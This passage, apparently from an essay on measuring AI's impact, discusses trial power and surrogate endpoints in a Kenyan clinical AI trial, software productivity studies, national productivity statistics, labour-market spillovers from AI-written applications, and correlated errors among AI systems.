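A trial's statistical power is its chance of finding a significant result if the effect is really there. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power with a 5% threshold, which means that a useless treatment would produce a significant difference only 5% of the time. For two equal groups with failure rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of patients needed is

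patients per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. To detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.8%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0177) / 0.002², or about 73,000 patients per group. Because the difference is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of patients.

| Fall in treatment failure | Patients per group | Patients per group with a design effect of 1.5 |
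|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 3,500 |
| 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 16,000 |
| 2.0% to 1.74% | 43,000 | 64,000 |
| 2.0% to 1.8% | 73,000 | 110,000 |

Agweyu and colleagues planned for a halving of treatment failure, the top row, and set a target of 9,000 patients to allow for clustering and dropouts. The 2025 study suggested a much smaller effect. If every treatment failure came from a treatment error, and all errors were equally dangerous, 13% fewer errors would mean 13% fewer failures. The failure rate would fall from 2.0% to 1.74%, a drop about a quarter as large as planned. The true effect could be larger if the tool mainly catches the most dangerous errors, as its red alerts should, or smaller because patients also get worse for reasons clinicians can't control.

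Detecting that fall would take about 128,000 patients in all. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's researchers, gave NPR a similar figure of 139,000 for detecting a meaningful difference. With the number of patients it enrolled, the trial had only about a 9% chance of detecting a real fall from 2.0% to 1.8%.

We can therefore say that the trial detected no effect, but not that the tool had none. The interval of 0.55 to 1.08 is compatible with odds of failure anywhere from 45% lower to 8% higher. In absolute terms, the researchers estimate between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients. At the usual level of confidence, they can rule out the halving they designed the trial to find, but not a small benefit, no benefit or slight harm.

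A benefit too small for this trial to detect could still be worth having. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so cutting the rate of treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.8% would prevent 800 failures a year. At 4 cents a visit, the model would cost $16,000 a year to run, or $20 for each failure prevented. That leaves out the cost of software, training and clinicians' time, but the model might be good value even at several times the price.

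Claims that the tool is safe need the same caution. Fourteen patients in the tool group and 17 in the control group died or went to hospital, an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 with an interval of 0.30 to 1.94. The interval includes the possibility that the tool nearly doubles the odds of a serious event. The researchers call the tool safe, partly because independent reviewers traced none of these events to it, but acknowledge that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms.

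### When an intermediate measure can stand in

An intermediate measure is an early measurement used to stand in for a later outcome, as error rates might stand in for recovery. Medical researchers call it a surrogate endpoint. Intermediate measures are attractive because they can require much smaller samples. Without adjusting for clustering, detecting the fall in treatment errors from 57% to 49% takes about 750 rated visits per group, while detecting the same relative fall in treatment failures takes about 43,000 patients per group.

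The biostatistician Ross Prentice set out in 1989, in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, when such a substitution is valid. The measure has to predict the outcome, and it has to capture the treatment's whole effect on it. If T is the treatment, S the intermediate measure and Y the outcome, the second condition is

P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S)

In other words, once researchers know a patient's intermediate result, knowing whether the patient had the treatment tells them nothing more about the outcome.

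Suppose treatment fails after 1% of visits without a treatment error and 2.8% of visits with one. If the tool cuts the error rate from 57% to 49%, the overall failure rate should drop from about 2.03% to 1.88%. This prediction assumes that a visit rated free of errors is equally good with or without the tool. If the tool only made the notes look better, some visits rated free of errors would still have them, and the failure rate would stay at about 2.03%.

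The condition also fails if the tool affects patients in ways the measure leaves out. In the 2025 study, visits took about 16 minutes with the tool and 13 without. Longer visits might help the patient in the room while making others wait. A rating of the notes would not capture the effect on those who gave up and went home.

Checking Prentice's condition takes data on the outcome both with and without the treatment, often from a trial as large as the one the researchers hoped to avoid. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, offer a way to use existing data instead. They combine several early measures into a single prediction of the later outcome:

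index = E[Y | S₁, S₂, …, Sₖ]

E means the average value of Y among people with those early results. Researchers first learn the relationship between the early measures and the outcome from a dataset that includes both. They then calculate the index for everyone in a new experiment and compare the average index in the two groups. In data from a Californian job-training experiment, a year and a half of employment records was enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years.

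Several early measures are more likely than one to capture the whole effect, but the method still assumes that they do. It also assumes that these measures predict the outcome in the same way in both datasets. Penda could use old records to learn how notes, prescriptions and return visits predict later hospital stays. But if AI Consult changes how clinicians write notes, a detailed note may no longer predict hospital stays as it did in the old records.

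### A stand-in that improved while patients died

Choosing a treatment because it improves a measure can be disastrous, even when that measure predicts the outcome well. After a heart attack, people with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die. Doctors in the 1980s therefore prescribed drugs to suppress the irregular beats, expecting to save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which Echt and colleagues reported in 1991, tested two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide. The researchers randomised only patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already suppressed, so every patient on the drugs had already improved on the intermediate measure. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo. The drugs had a dangerous effect on the heart that counting irregular beats did not capture, so the count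 did not meet Prentice's condition.

Nothing in the AI Consult studies is comparable to this, but Korom and colleagues found a milder case of a misleading measure. Penda asks patients whether they later sought care elsewhere, which could be a sign that the first visit went badly. Patients who had received inappropriate drugs sought care elsewhere less often than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%). They may have been satisfied because they got the medicine they wanted. A developer who tuned the tool to reduce visits elsewhere might encourage unnecessary prescriptions.

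### How far to trust intermediate measures

The argument for intermediate measures is strongest when other studies have already shown that improving them improves outcomes. If trials have shown that a blood pressure drug prevents strokes, a study of an AI tool may only need to show that more of the right patients get the drug and take it, because repeating the stroke trial would add little.

Outcomes can also mislead. A 14-day trial would not detect the benefit of a tool that prevents strokes ten years later. In routine care, many conditions clear up by themselves. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, told the University of Birmingham that even meaningful improvements in clinical reasoning may therefore produce only small changes in outcomes. Agweyu and colleagues call it an open question which outcome suits a tool meant for all of primary care.

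The argument against using a stand-in for outcomes is that researchers usually want one when they lack the outcome data to validate it. Developers may also prefer the measures that their tools can most easily improve. Even a measure that correctly shows whether outcomes improved may not show by how much. A clinic cannot tell from a 13% fall in errors how many patients will recover sooner.

These objections apply much more to some measures than to others. A good intermediate measure is whether a patient with a positive malaria test received the right drug, because the test is independent of the notes and the drug is known to work. The comprehensiveness of a note is a poor measure, since a tool can improve the note without changing the care. AI Consult's clearest gains are in expert ratings of the notes, which are a better measure than comprehensiveness but a weaker one than malaria treatment.

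That may be enough for a clinic chain considering a tool that costs 4 cents a visit. A health ministry choosing between AI Consult and more doctors would want better evidence, because such evidence already exists for adding doctors. Abaluck and colleagues cite a large Nigerian trial in which adding one doctor to a public clinic significantly improved patients' outcomes.

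## From faster tasks to a firm's output and the economy

Attenuation is the shrinking of a measured gain between a single task and the final output. It was hard to measure in the Kenyan clinics because treatment so rarely failed. It is easier to measure in software, where developers leave a dated record of almost every step from writing code to publishing a program. Researchers can count the output of each step and see where a gain shrinks.

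### Counting software at every stage

Much of this record is on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. A developer writes lines of code in files, then saves a set of related changes, with a short description, as a commit. The developer puts commits into a pull request to ask colleagues to review the changes and merge them into the main version. Each project's code is kept in its own repository, and from time to time its developers package the code as a numbered release for people to install.

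*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to estimate how three generations of AI tools changed each of these counts. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents edit files and run code while the developer watches. Autonomous agents take on a whole task and submit a pull request. The table gives the average increase per developer 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

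| What the researchers counted | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 25% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured | 30% |

The headline figures of 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases are rounded sums of the gains from autocomplete and agents. No single group of developers showed a 180% increase in commits, because the autocomplete figures come from people who adopted it in 2022 and the agent figures from people who adopted agents in 2025. If the second group already used autocomplete, the gains would compound to about 230% for commits and 33% for releases. Under either calculation, commits increased much more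 than releases.

Some of that gap may arise because the two figures cover different groups of developers. The researchers could calculate a percentage change in releases only for developers who had published at least one in the weeks before adoption, and most had not. Those who had were probably more active, and AI increased commits less among active developers. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and 62% in the most active. But even 62% is about three times the 20% gain in releases, so the difference between the groups can't explain the whole gap.

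Counting lines of code exaggerates the gain from AI, because AI tends to write longer code than people do. Counting releases may understate it, because a release with ten new features counts the same as one with a single feature. If commits rise to 2.8 times their old level and releases to 1.3 times, the average release could contain about twice as many commits as before.

Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at whether people used the new software. The number of new apps in Apple's App Store rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 a month by April 2026. But total use of new apps in their first three months, judged by ratings or downloads, did not rise in any of the four marketplaces the researchers studied. The share of new App Store apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%.

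The extra apps may be worse, or people may have no more time for apps than before. We can't distinguish between these explanations from the data. An app that five people rely on every day would also look like a failure by this measure, but most of the extra apps are probably not like that.

### Guarding against bias without a trial

Nobody assigned the tools at random, and developers often pick up a new tool at the start of a busy period, when their output would have risen anyway. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter to a developer with a similar number of past commits who had opened a pull request exactly one year before the adoption date. They used the earlier year because many developers who appear not to use AI in 2025 may be using it privately. Their matched event study follows both groups for weeks before and after the adoption date and compares the changes in their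 output.

Comparing developers with the previous year means that anything else that changed for them between the two years could look like an effect of AI. The researchers therefore ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. People who subscribed to GitHub Pro, a paid account, had a burst of activity that soon faded. Commits among people who adopted Docker, which packages software so it runs on different computers, settled about 23% higher. Docker itself may have caused some of that increase, so the bias is probably smaller than 23%. The 23% is far below the 109% for interactive agents, but fairly close to the 36% for autocomplete.

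The autocomplete result can be checked more reliably, against earlier field experiments that assigned the same tool at random and found a gain of about 26%. Before adoption, adopters and their matches had also followed similar trends at every stage from lines of code to releases.

Other limits are harder to check. The study covers public repositories, so it leaves out the software that many companies write for themselves. It measures quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads. Demirer and colleagues also warn that the figures may not apply to other work, because software is the most advanced use of generative AI.

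### The weak-link model

One explanation for attenuation is that AI speeds up some steps while people still do the others at their old pace. Code that nobody has reviewed can't safely go into a release, however quickly the AI wrote it. Economists call this the weak-link hypothesis. A simple version has one formula:

Y = (aX^r + (1 − a)H^r)^(1/r)

Y is final output, X is the work that AI speeds up, such as writing code, and H is the human effort that has to go with it, such as review. The weight a sets how much output depends on X. The exponent r comes from the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of the other:

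r = (σ − 1)/σ

Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at about 0.25, which makes r equal to −3. For illustration, give the two inputs equal weights, so a = 0.5, and start with X and H both at 1, which makes Y equal to 1. Now let AI raise X to 2.8, as it did for commits, while H stays at 1:

Y = (0.5 × 2.8⁻³ + 0.5 × 1⁻³)^(−1/3) = (0.023 + 0.5)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.24

Output rises by 24%. As X grows without limit, its term shrinks to zero and Y approaches 0.5^(−1/3), or about 1.26. Extra code can therefore raise output by at most about 26%, and the increase to 2.8 already achieves most of that.

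The 26% depends on the illustrative weights and on the elasticity. With equal weights, output could at most double at an elasticity of 0.5 and rise eightfold at 0.75. At an elasticity of 1 or more, output has no upper limit, because enough code could make up for any shortage of review.

The model the researchers fitted to their data has a weight of 0.75 on the earlier stage's output and applies the formula once for each step from lines of code to releases. Autocomplete suits this exercise because it helps only with writing code. Starting from its 228% gain in lines, the formula gives these predictions:

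| Stage | Measured gain from autocomplete | Gain the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 51% | 54% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% |

The fit is good, but the researchers chose the two parameters to match these five numbers and assumed that both are the same at every stage. They call the evidence suggestive. The predictions for agents are a better test, since the researchers did not use those figures to fit the model. With these parameters, even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%, whereas interactive agents raised them by 20%, probably because agents also help with later steps, for instance by summarising changes for a reviewer.

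That suggests the easiest way past the limit is to increase H. In the equal-weights example, raising H from 1 to 1.5 while X stays at 2.8 lifts the gain in output from 24% to about 80%. AI could raise H by speeding up review, or a company could raise it by having developers spend the time they save on reviewing each other's work. The model excludes the second option because it holds human effort fixed, so it may be too pessimistic about firms that reorganise. In Eastwood's MIT Sloan article *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer recommends such a change, with companies moving people towards merging, releasing and maintaining software.

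### Assigning tasks or developers

A randomised trial would avoid most doubts about who adopts AI and when, but researchers still have to choose what to assign at random. METR (2026) describes two trials that assigned tasks. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI for each one, and recorded how long it took. In the first trial, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39% longer).

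That result concerns the tools of early 2025. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had been in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true reduction was probably larger and judges its estimates unreliable.

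The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them refused to take part, though a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take AI 2 hours but take them 20.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves one hour on eight of them and nine hours on the other two, so it saves 26 of the 100 hours. If the developer leaves those two out of the trial, the measured saving falls from 26% to 10%. Random assignment doesn't correct this, because the tasks were left out before it took place.

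Time per task had also become a poor measure. Some developers started an agent on one task and worked on another while they waited. If someone runs three agents at once and finishes three one-hour tasks in an hour, a log may record an hour for each task and therefore no time saved, although output per hour has tripled. Some developers also said that AI changed which tasks they attempted or how good the work was.

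METR could instead assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers without AI would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks. Researchers could also count everything each developer finished in a month, which would avoid the problem of overlapping hours.

Randomly assigning developers, rather than tasks, to AI or no AI would make recruitment harder, since people who won't give up AI for half their tasks are even less likely to give it up for all of them. The estimate would also be less precise. Differences in skill largely cancel out when each developer does some tasks with AI and some without, but they remain in a comparison between separate groups of developers. If the standard deviation of developers' monthly output were half the average, a trial would need about 98 developers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% gain, and METR had 57 in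 total.

METR is considering other designs, including shorter trials with higher pay and trials in which everyone does the same set tasks. Set tasks would stop developers from choosing which tasks to leave out, but would be less representative of their normal work. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says its new data suggest that recent models speed developers up materially, even though this kind of trial can no longer show by how much.

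### A company that doubled its pull requests

Companies want to know how their output changes when everyone has AI, which neither METR trial could measure. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2.

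It is uncertain how much of that came from AI. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change in coworkers' output over the same months, and estimated an increase to about 1.5 times. This comparison removes the effect of anything that influenced the whole company at once, such as pressure to meet the target. But it also removes any help from AI that reached everyone, including automated reviewers. The researchers therefore put AI's effect somewhere between 1.5 and 2.09 times.

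Even the figure of 1.5 depends on heavy AI users being comparable with other developers, but more productive developers may simply use AI more. Other statistical methods gave smaller estimates of the average effect of adoption, and one was not statistically significant.

A public target also gives people a reason to split one change into several small pull requests. This doesn't seem to have happened, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. But bug fixes rose faster than other work, and the researchers couldn't tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones that AI had introduced.

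Most of the strain fell on the reviewers. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

In the weak-link model, the company got past its bottleneck by letting AI do much of the reviewing. Whether that was worthwhile depends on code quality, which the study measures only roughly. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But this measure would miss code that works today and is hard to maintain in two years, and fewer people now read the code closely enough to notice.

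The doubling is compatible with the small rise in releases across GitHub, because a pull request comes before the final product. Demirer and colleagues also found that pull requests rose about two and a half times. The study by He and colleagues did not measure releases, sales or customers' use of the software, so it doesn't show that the company's output doubled. It also doesn't count all the costs. Spending on one AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times.

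This company was also close to ideal for AI, because it had many new repositories and did not limit how much developers could spend on the tools. Adopting AI raised a developer's pull requests by about 44% in repositories created since 2022. The estimate for older repositories was 12%, small enough to be due to chance.

The two software studies disagree about why gains grow over time. Demirer and colleagues credit better models, because the gain among early users of Anthropic's Claude Code rose sharply after the release of Claude Opus 4.5. In the other study, He and colleagues found that gains grew with a developer's accumulated use of AI, and that the gap between users and non-users did not widen after new models came out. But few non-users were left by then, so their test could easily have missed an effect. The answer matters to a company planning its budget, because it can buy a better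 model at once but has to wait for its staff to gain experience.

### Why national productivity figures can't settle it

If AI speeds up so much work, people might expect to see the effect in national statistics. The usual measure is labour productivity, or output per hour, which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates by dividing an index of real output by an index of hours worked. In *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, the Bureau first estimated that productivity rose 2.1% between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. It revised the figure to 2.4% in *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published in December 2026.

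Neither number is unusual. US productivity has grown by an average of 2.2% a year since 1947, and 2.3% since the end of 2019. Growth has picked up from 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, but nobody can observe how the same economy would have done without AI.

Causes other than AI may also explain the recent pickup in US productivity. According to International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026), Federal Reserve research attributes much of it to investment and to heavier use of equipment and labour. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that the pickup probably reflects causes already at work before generative AI spread. They also find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

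Light use of AI is one reason the national figure can't disprove the gains found in task studies either. Suppose AI makes some workers 60% more productive at their main task, and that gain shrinks to 20% in their final output. If these workers produce a tenth of the economy's output, national productivity rises by about 2%. Spread over four years, that is half a percentage point a year, enough to raise growth from 1.9% to 2.4%. Both rates are ordinary, and the government's revision between its two estimates was more than half as large as the whole effect.

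Gains may also take time to appear. Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, points out that people in small studies often receive training and instructions to use the tool, whereas ordinary workers may not know how to use it well. A company that hires people to work out what AI is good for adds hours before it adds output, which lowers its measured productivity at first. Economists call a fall followed by a rise a J-curve. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, found that executives at US firms report larger gains than the researchers could measure. The executives may be seeing benefits that don't yet show in the accounts, or overestimating them.

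Economists therefore read the same figures differently. In July 2026 the Chinese news outlet Yicai quoted Jason Furman, a former White House economic adviser, as estimating that AI accounted for perhaps half a percentage point of the productivity growth since 2019, which was about 14%. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD told Yicai that the growth in 2024 and 2025 did not come from total factor productivity, the part of growth that more labour and capital can't explain. He saw no "AI miracle" in the data.

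Earlier in the year, Fortune (2026) reported a similar disagreement. Job growth for 2025 had been revised down from 584,000 jobs to 181,000, and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson took this as a sign that AI's effect was becoming visible. If the economy produced the same output with fewer workers than statisticians had thought, productivity must have been higher. But this calculation can't show whether AI was the cause. Torsten Slok, another economist, saw no sign of AI in the data on employment, productivity or inflation.

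Statistics for a single industry are closer to the people using AI than statistics for the whole economy. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per worker in that sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centres, rose 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Across the whole economy, output per worker rose 2.2%.

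This could be an early effect of AI, but the sector's productivity had already been growing by 7.7% a year since 2010, so only about six percentage points are above that trend. Data centres also need few staff, so selling more computing power raises output per worker even if AI makes nobody's job faster. The sector employs only 1.8% of workers. Even if it produced three times that share of national output, the extra six points would add about 0.3 points to national growth.

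Cakir Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter*, compared industries more widely for the Kansas City Fed. Productivity grew faster in industries that had adopted more AI, but adoption explained little of the national increase. The comparison can't show that AI caused the faster growth, because industries that were already improving quickly may have been quicker to adopt it. To test whether AI was the cause, researchers would need to compare similar firms that got AI at different times and track their sales. Even then, they couldn't just add up the firms' gains, because one firm's extra sales may come from its competitors.

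The national figure for output per hour does rule out the boldest claims about AI. If AI had doubled the final output of even a tenth of the economy in the past year, that alone would have raised the figure by about 10%.

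## Effects that appear only when many people use AI

Some effects of AI exist only among many people, so no test of a single user can reveal them.

Widespread use of AI can affect people who don't use it. It can also produce *correlated errors*, which are mistakes that different decision-makers make about the same people, for instance because they all bought similar software. Some harms are too slight or too rare to notice in one user but become serious when millions of people use the same product.

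### Sharing twenty interviews

Suppose 100 people apply to employers who will interview 20 of them. Each applicant's chance is proportional to the strength of their letter, and the job-application tool doubles that strength from 1 to 2. If k people use the tool, the letters have a total strength of 100 + k, so

user's chance = 20 × 2 / (100 + k)

non-user's chance = 20 × 1 / (100 + k)

| People using the tool | Chance for a user | Chance for a non-user | Difference | Average for all 100 |
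|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20% | – | 20% |
| 10 | 36.4% | 18.2% | 18.2 points | 20% |
| 50 | 26.7% | 13.3% | 13.3 points | 20% |
| 90 | 21.1% | 10.5% | 10.5 points | 20% |
| 100 | 20% | – | – | 20% |

In a trial that gave the tool to 10, 50 or 90 of the 100 applicants, chosen at random, it would appear to double their chance of an interview. But once all 100 have the tool, each applicant's chance is 20% again.

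Part of the difference that such a trial measures is the control group's loss. With 50 users, each user's chance is 6.7 points higher than it would be without the tool, and each non-user's chance is 6.7 points lower, so half of the 13.3-point difference is the non-users' loss.

Each applicant still has good reason to use the tool. The last person writing without it has about a 10% chance of an interview and could raise that to 20% by using it. All 100 might end up paying for the tool and having the same chance of an interview as when nobody used it.

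The trial misleads because it relies on the *no-interference assumption*, which is that a person's outcome does not depend on who else gets the treatment. Statisticians include this in the "stable unit treatment value assumption", or SUTVA. To do without it, let Y(d, p) be the average outcome for people with treatment status d (1 with the tool, 0 without) when a share p of everyone has the tool. A trial estimates

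Y(1, p) − Y(0, p)

but a government that is thinking of giving the tool to everyone needs to know

Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0)

In the example, with p at 0.1, the trial's answer is 18.2 points and the government's is zero.

Making the trial smaller doesn't solve the problem. If only one applicant in 100 has the tool, each of the others loses about 0.2 points, which is far too little to detect, and the trial measures the user's own gain almost correctly. But the 99 losses add up to exactly that gain, so losses too small to bias a trial can cancel the whole benefit.

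This example fixes the number of interviews at 20, but in a real labour market the number can change. If better letters help employers recognise suitable people, employers might fill more vacancies or make better matches, and the average could rise.

### Evidence on assisted applications

*Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) reports the largest trial of writing help for jobseekers, which predates ChatGPT. The trial included 480,948 people who joined an online labour market in the summer of 2021. A randomly chosen half got software that suggested corrections to the spelling, grammar and style of their CVs. Among people the platform approved, about 3.3% of those with the software found work within a month, compared with 3.1% of those without it, a relative increase of 8%.

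Employers were just as satisfied with the people they hired from the assisted group. This suggests the software made CVs clearer without misleading employers into hiring worse workers.

Wiles and colleagues say that their trial can't measure crowd-out, meaning jobs that the assisted group took from other people. They expect it to be small, because newcomers compete with established workers on the platform. This is a good reason to think that the control group lost little, and so that the 8% estimate is about right for the newcomers themselves. But it doesn't show that total crowd-out was small, because the losses could be spread thinly over many established workers.

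A later study could examine the whole market as well as individuals. In April 2023, the platform Freelancer.com gave workers on some of its paid plans a button that drafts a cover letter from the job description. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examined 5.8 million applications from before and after the launch. Workers with access sent letters that matched the job description more closely, and employers contacted them 5.2% more often. The increase in contact could disappear if workers with access were already pulling slightly ahead of the others.

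Workers used the button for about 17% of all letters after the launch, which is enough for effects on the market to show. But wages and the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or finished work did not visibly change. This is what we would expect from the example of the 20 interviews, although the data cover only about the first five months.

Employers also came to rely less on the letters. Before the launch, a closely matched letter was a good sign that the employer would get in touch. That relationship weakened by 52% afterwards, and by 36% even among letters that workers wrote without the button. So people who tailored their letters by hand benefited less from doing so, which is a spillover from other workers' use of the button, although some of them may have been using ChatGPT.

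Employers relied less on letters and gave about 22% more weight to workers' reputation scores when choosing whom to contact. This may favour established workers over newcomers, and it makes the 5.2% figure harder to interpret. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the no-interference assumption fails in their study, but argue that changes in the market probably affected workers with and without access alike, since the two groups had sent similar letters with similar success before the launch. However, the workers with access had much better reputations (an average score of 0.77, against 0.59), so employers' greater emphasis on reputation could have helped them even if the button had done nothing.

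Individual users may not benefit either. *Labor market signals* (2026) found in two field experiments that language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that have little influence on employers.

Wide use of AI could also leave applicants worse off. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which AI makes it easier for weak applicants to imitate strong ones, so strong applicants have to produce something more impressive to stand out. This can take more effort than the AI saves, even if employers can still identify the strong applicants.

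### When every employer makes the same mistake

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same qualified person is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If all ten use the same screening system and it treats each applicant the same way every time, the chance is 10%. Out of a million qualified applicants, about 100,000 would then get no offer.

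An employer that tested its own system would find a 10% error rate whether employers used independent systems or a shared one. The total number of errors is also the same, averaging one wrongful rejection per person, but the errors are distributed differently. With independent systems, about 65% of qualified people are wrongly rejected at least once, but nearly all of them succeed elsewhere. With a shared system, 90% are never wrongly rejected, while the other 10% are wrongly rejected ten times.

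Whether shared errors are worse than independent ones depends on what people need. A jobseeker usually needs only one offer, so ten rejections do far more damage than one. A traveller who has to pass all ten security checks would be better off if the checks shared their errors, because the chance of a wrongful stop would be 10% instead of 65%.

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) measured how often commercial AI systems fail on the same cases. It used results from 2020 to 2022 for nine systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Three systems recognised facial expressions, three recognised spoken commands and three judged whether a text was positive or negative. For each of 11 test sets, the paper compared the number of cases that all three systems got wrong with the number expected if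 their errors were independent, which comes from multiplying the three error rates together. The table shows one test set for each task.

| Task and test set | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial expressions (FER+) | 15.6%, 31.6%, 32.3% | 1.6% | 6.6% |
| Spoken commands (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
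| Positive or negative text (WAIMAI) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

On all 11 test sets, every system failed on the same case more often than would be expected if their errors were independent. Improving one system did little for these shared failures. Amazon's text system became more accurate on the WAIMAI test set between 2020 and 2021, and it corrected 78 errors on texts that both of its rivals also got wrong. But it began to fail on 78 other texts that both rivals got wrong, so the number of texts that all three systems got wrong stayed the same.

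These figures don't show that the systems shared data or components, because some cases may be hard for any system. Suppose 20% of cases are hard, and three unrelated systems each err on 40% of the hard cases and 2.5% of the rest. Each has an overall error rate of 10%, yet all three are wrong in about 1.3% of cases, 13 times the 0.1% expected from multiplying their error rates.

Toups and colleagues found some support for this explanation. The systems were more likely to fail together on faces that human labellers disagreed about, but they also failed together on some that the labellers found clear. The researchers expect that shared data and components explain part of the pattern, but they can't test this because the companies disclose too little.

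When every system fails the same person, the cause matters to a regulator, even though it makes no difference to that person. Requiring employers to use different suppliers would help if shared components cause the errors, but it would help much less if the same applicants are hard for every system to judge.

People's errors coincide too. On 656 photographs of skin lesions, two dermatologists were right or wrong together even more often than two AI models were, relative to what independence would predict. So replacing people with AI does not necessarily make errors more alike. However, the two models failed together more often than independence would predict on the darkest skin and slightly less often on the lightest, a disparity the dermatologists did not show.

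All these systems predate today's chatbots, so the figures don't measure how similar current products' errors are. Toups and colleagues thought shared failures could become more common as companies build on the same few models.

### Small harms and a narrower science

Suppose a chatbot's advice seriously harms one user in 100,000 each year. A year-long trial with 10,000 users would have about a 10% chance of including at least one such case, and researchers who saw it would have little reason to blame the chatbot. Among 100 million users, the same rate would mean serious harm to 1,000 people a year.

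Other losses appear only when many people use AI. A scientist who moves to a topic with plenty of data may do better work there, with little effect on science as a whole. If thousands make the same move, there may be nobody left to study some questions.

Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, January 2026), looked for such effects in 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. They trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers had used AI, and it identified about 311,000, or 0.75%. They counted older statistical machine learning as AI, as well as chatbots. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and led their first research project 1.37 years sooner.

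To measure how much ground a group of papers covers, the researchers turned each paper into a point in a space of 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then drew samples of AI papers and of other papers, and calculated what they call the knowledge extent of each sample:

knowledge extent = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

Here pᵢ is the position of paper i, c is the centre of the sample, and the formula gives the distance from the centre to the farthest paper. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. This figure measures distance, so it does not mean that AI papers covered 4.63% fewer topics. The distance to the farthest paper also depends heavily on a few unusual papers. AI papers were also more concentrated on a second measure, which reflects how evenly papers spread across subjects.

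Scientists who use AI may have other advantages, such as better funding or stronger technical skills, that would have made them successful anyway. Identifying AI users by their papers also introduces a bias. If 1% of papers used AI at random, a scientist with 100 papers would have a 63% chance of at least one AI paper, and a scientist with ten papers would have a 10% chance. AI users would then appear more productive even if AI did not help them.

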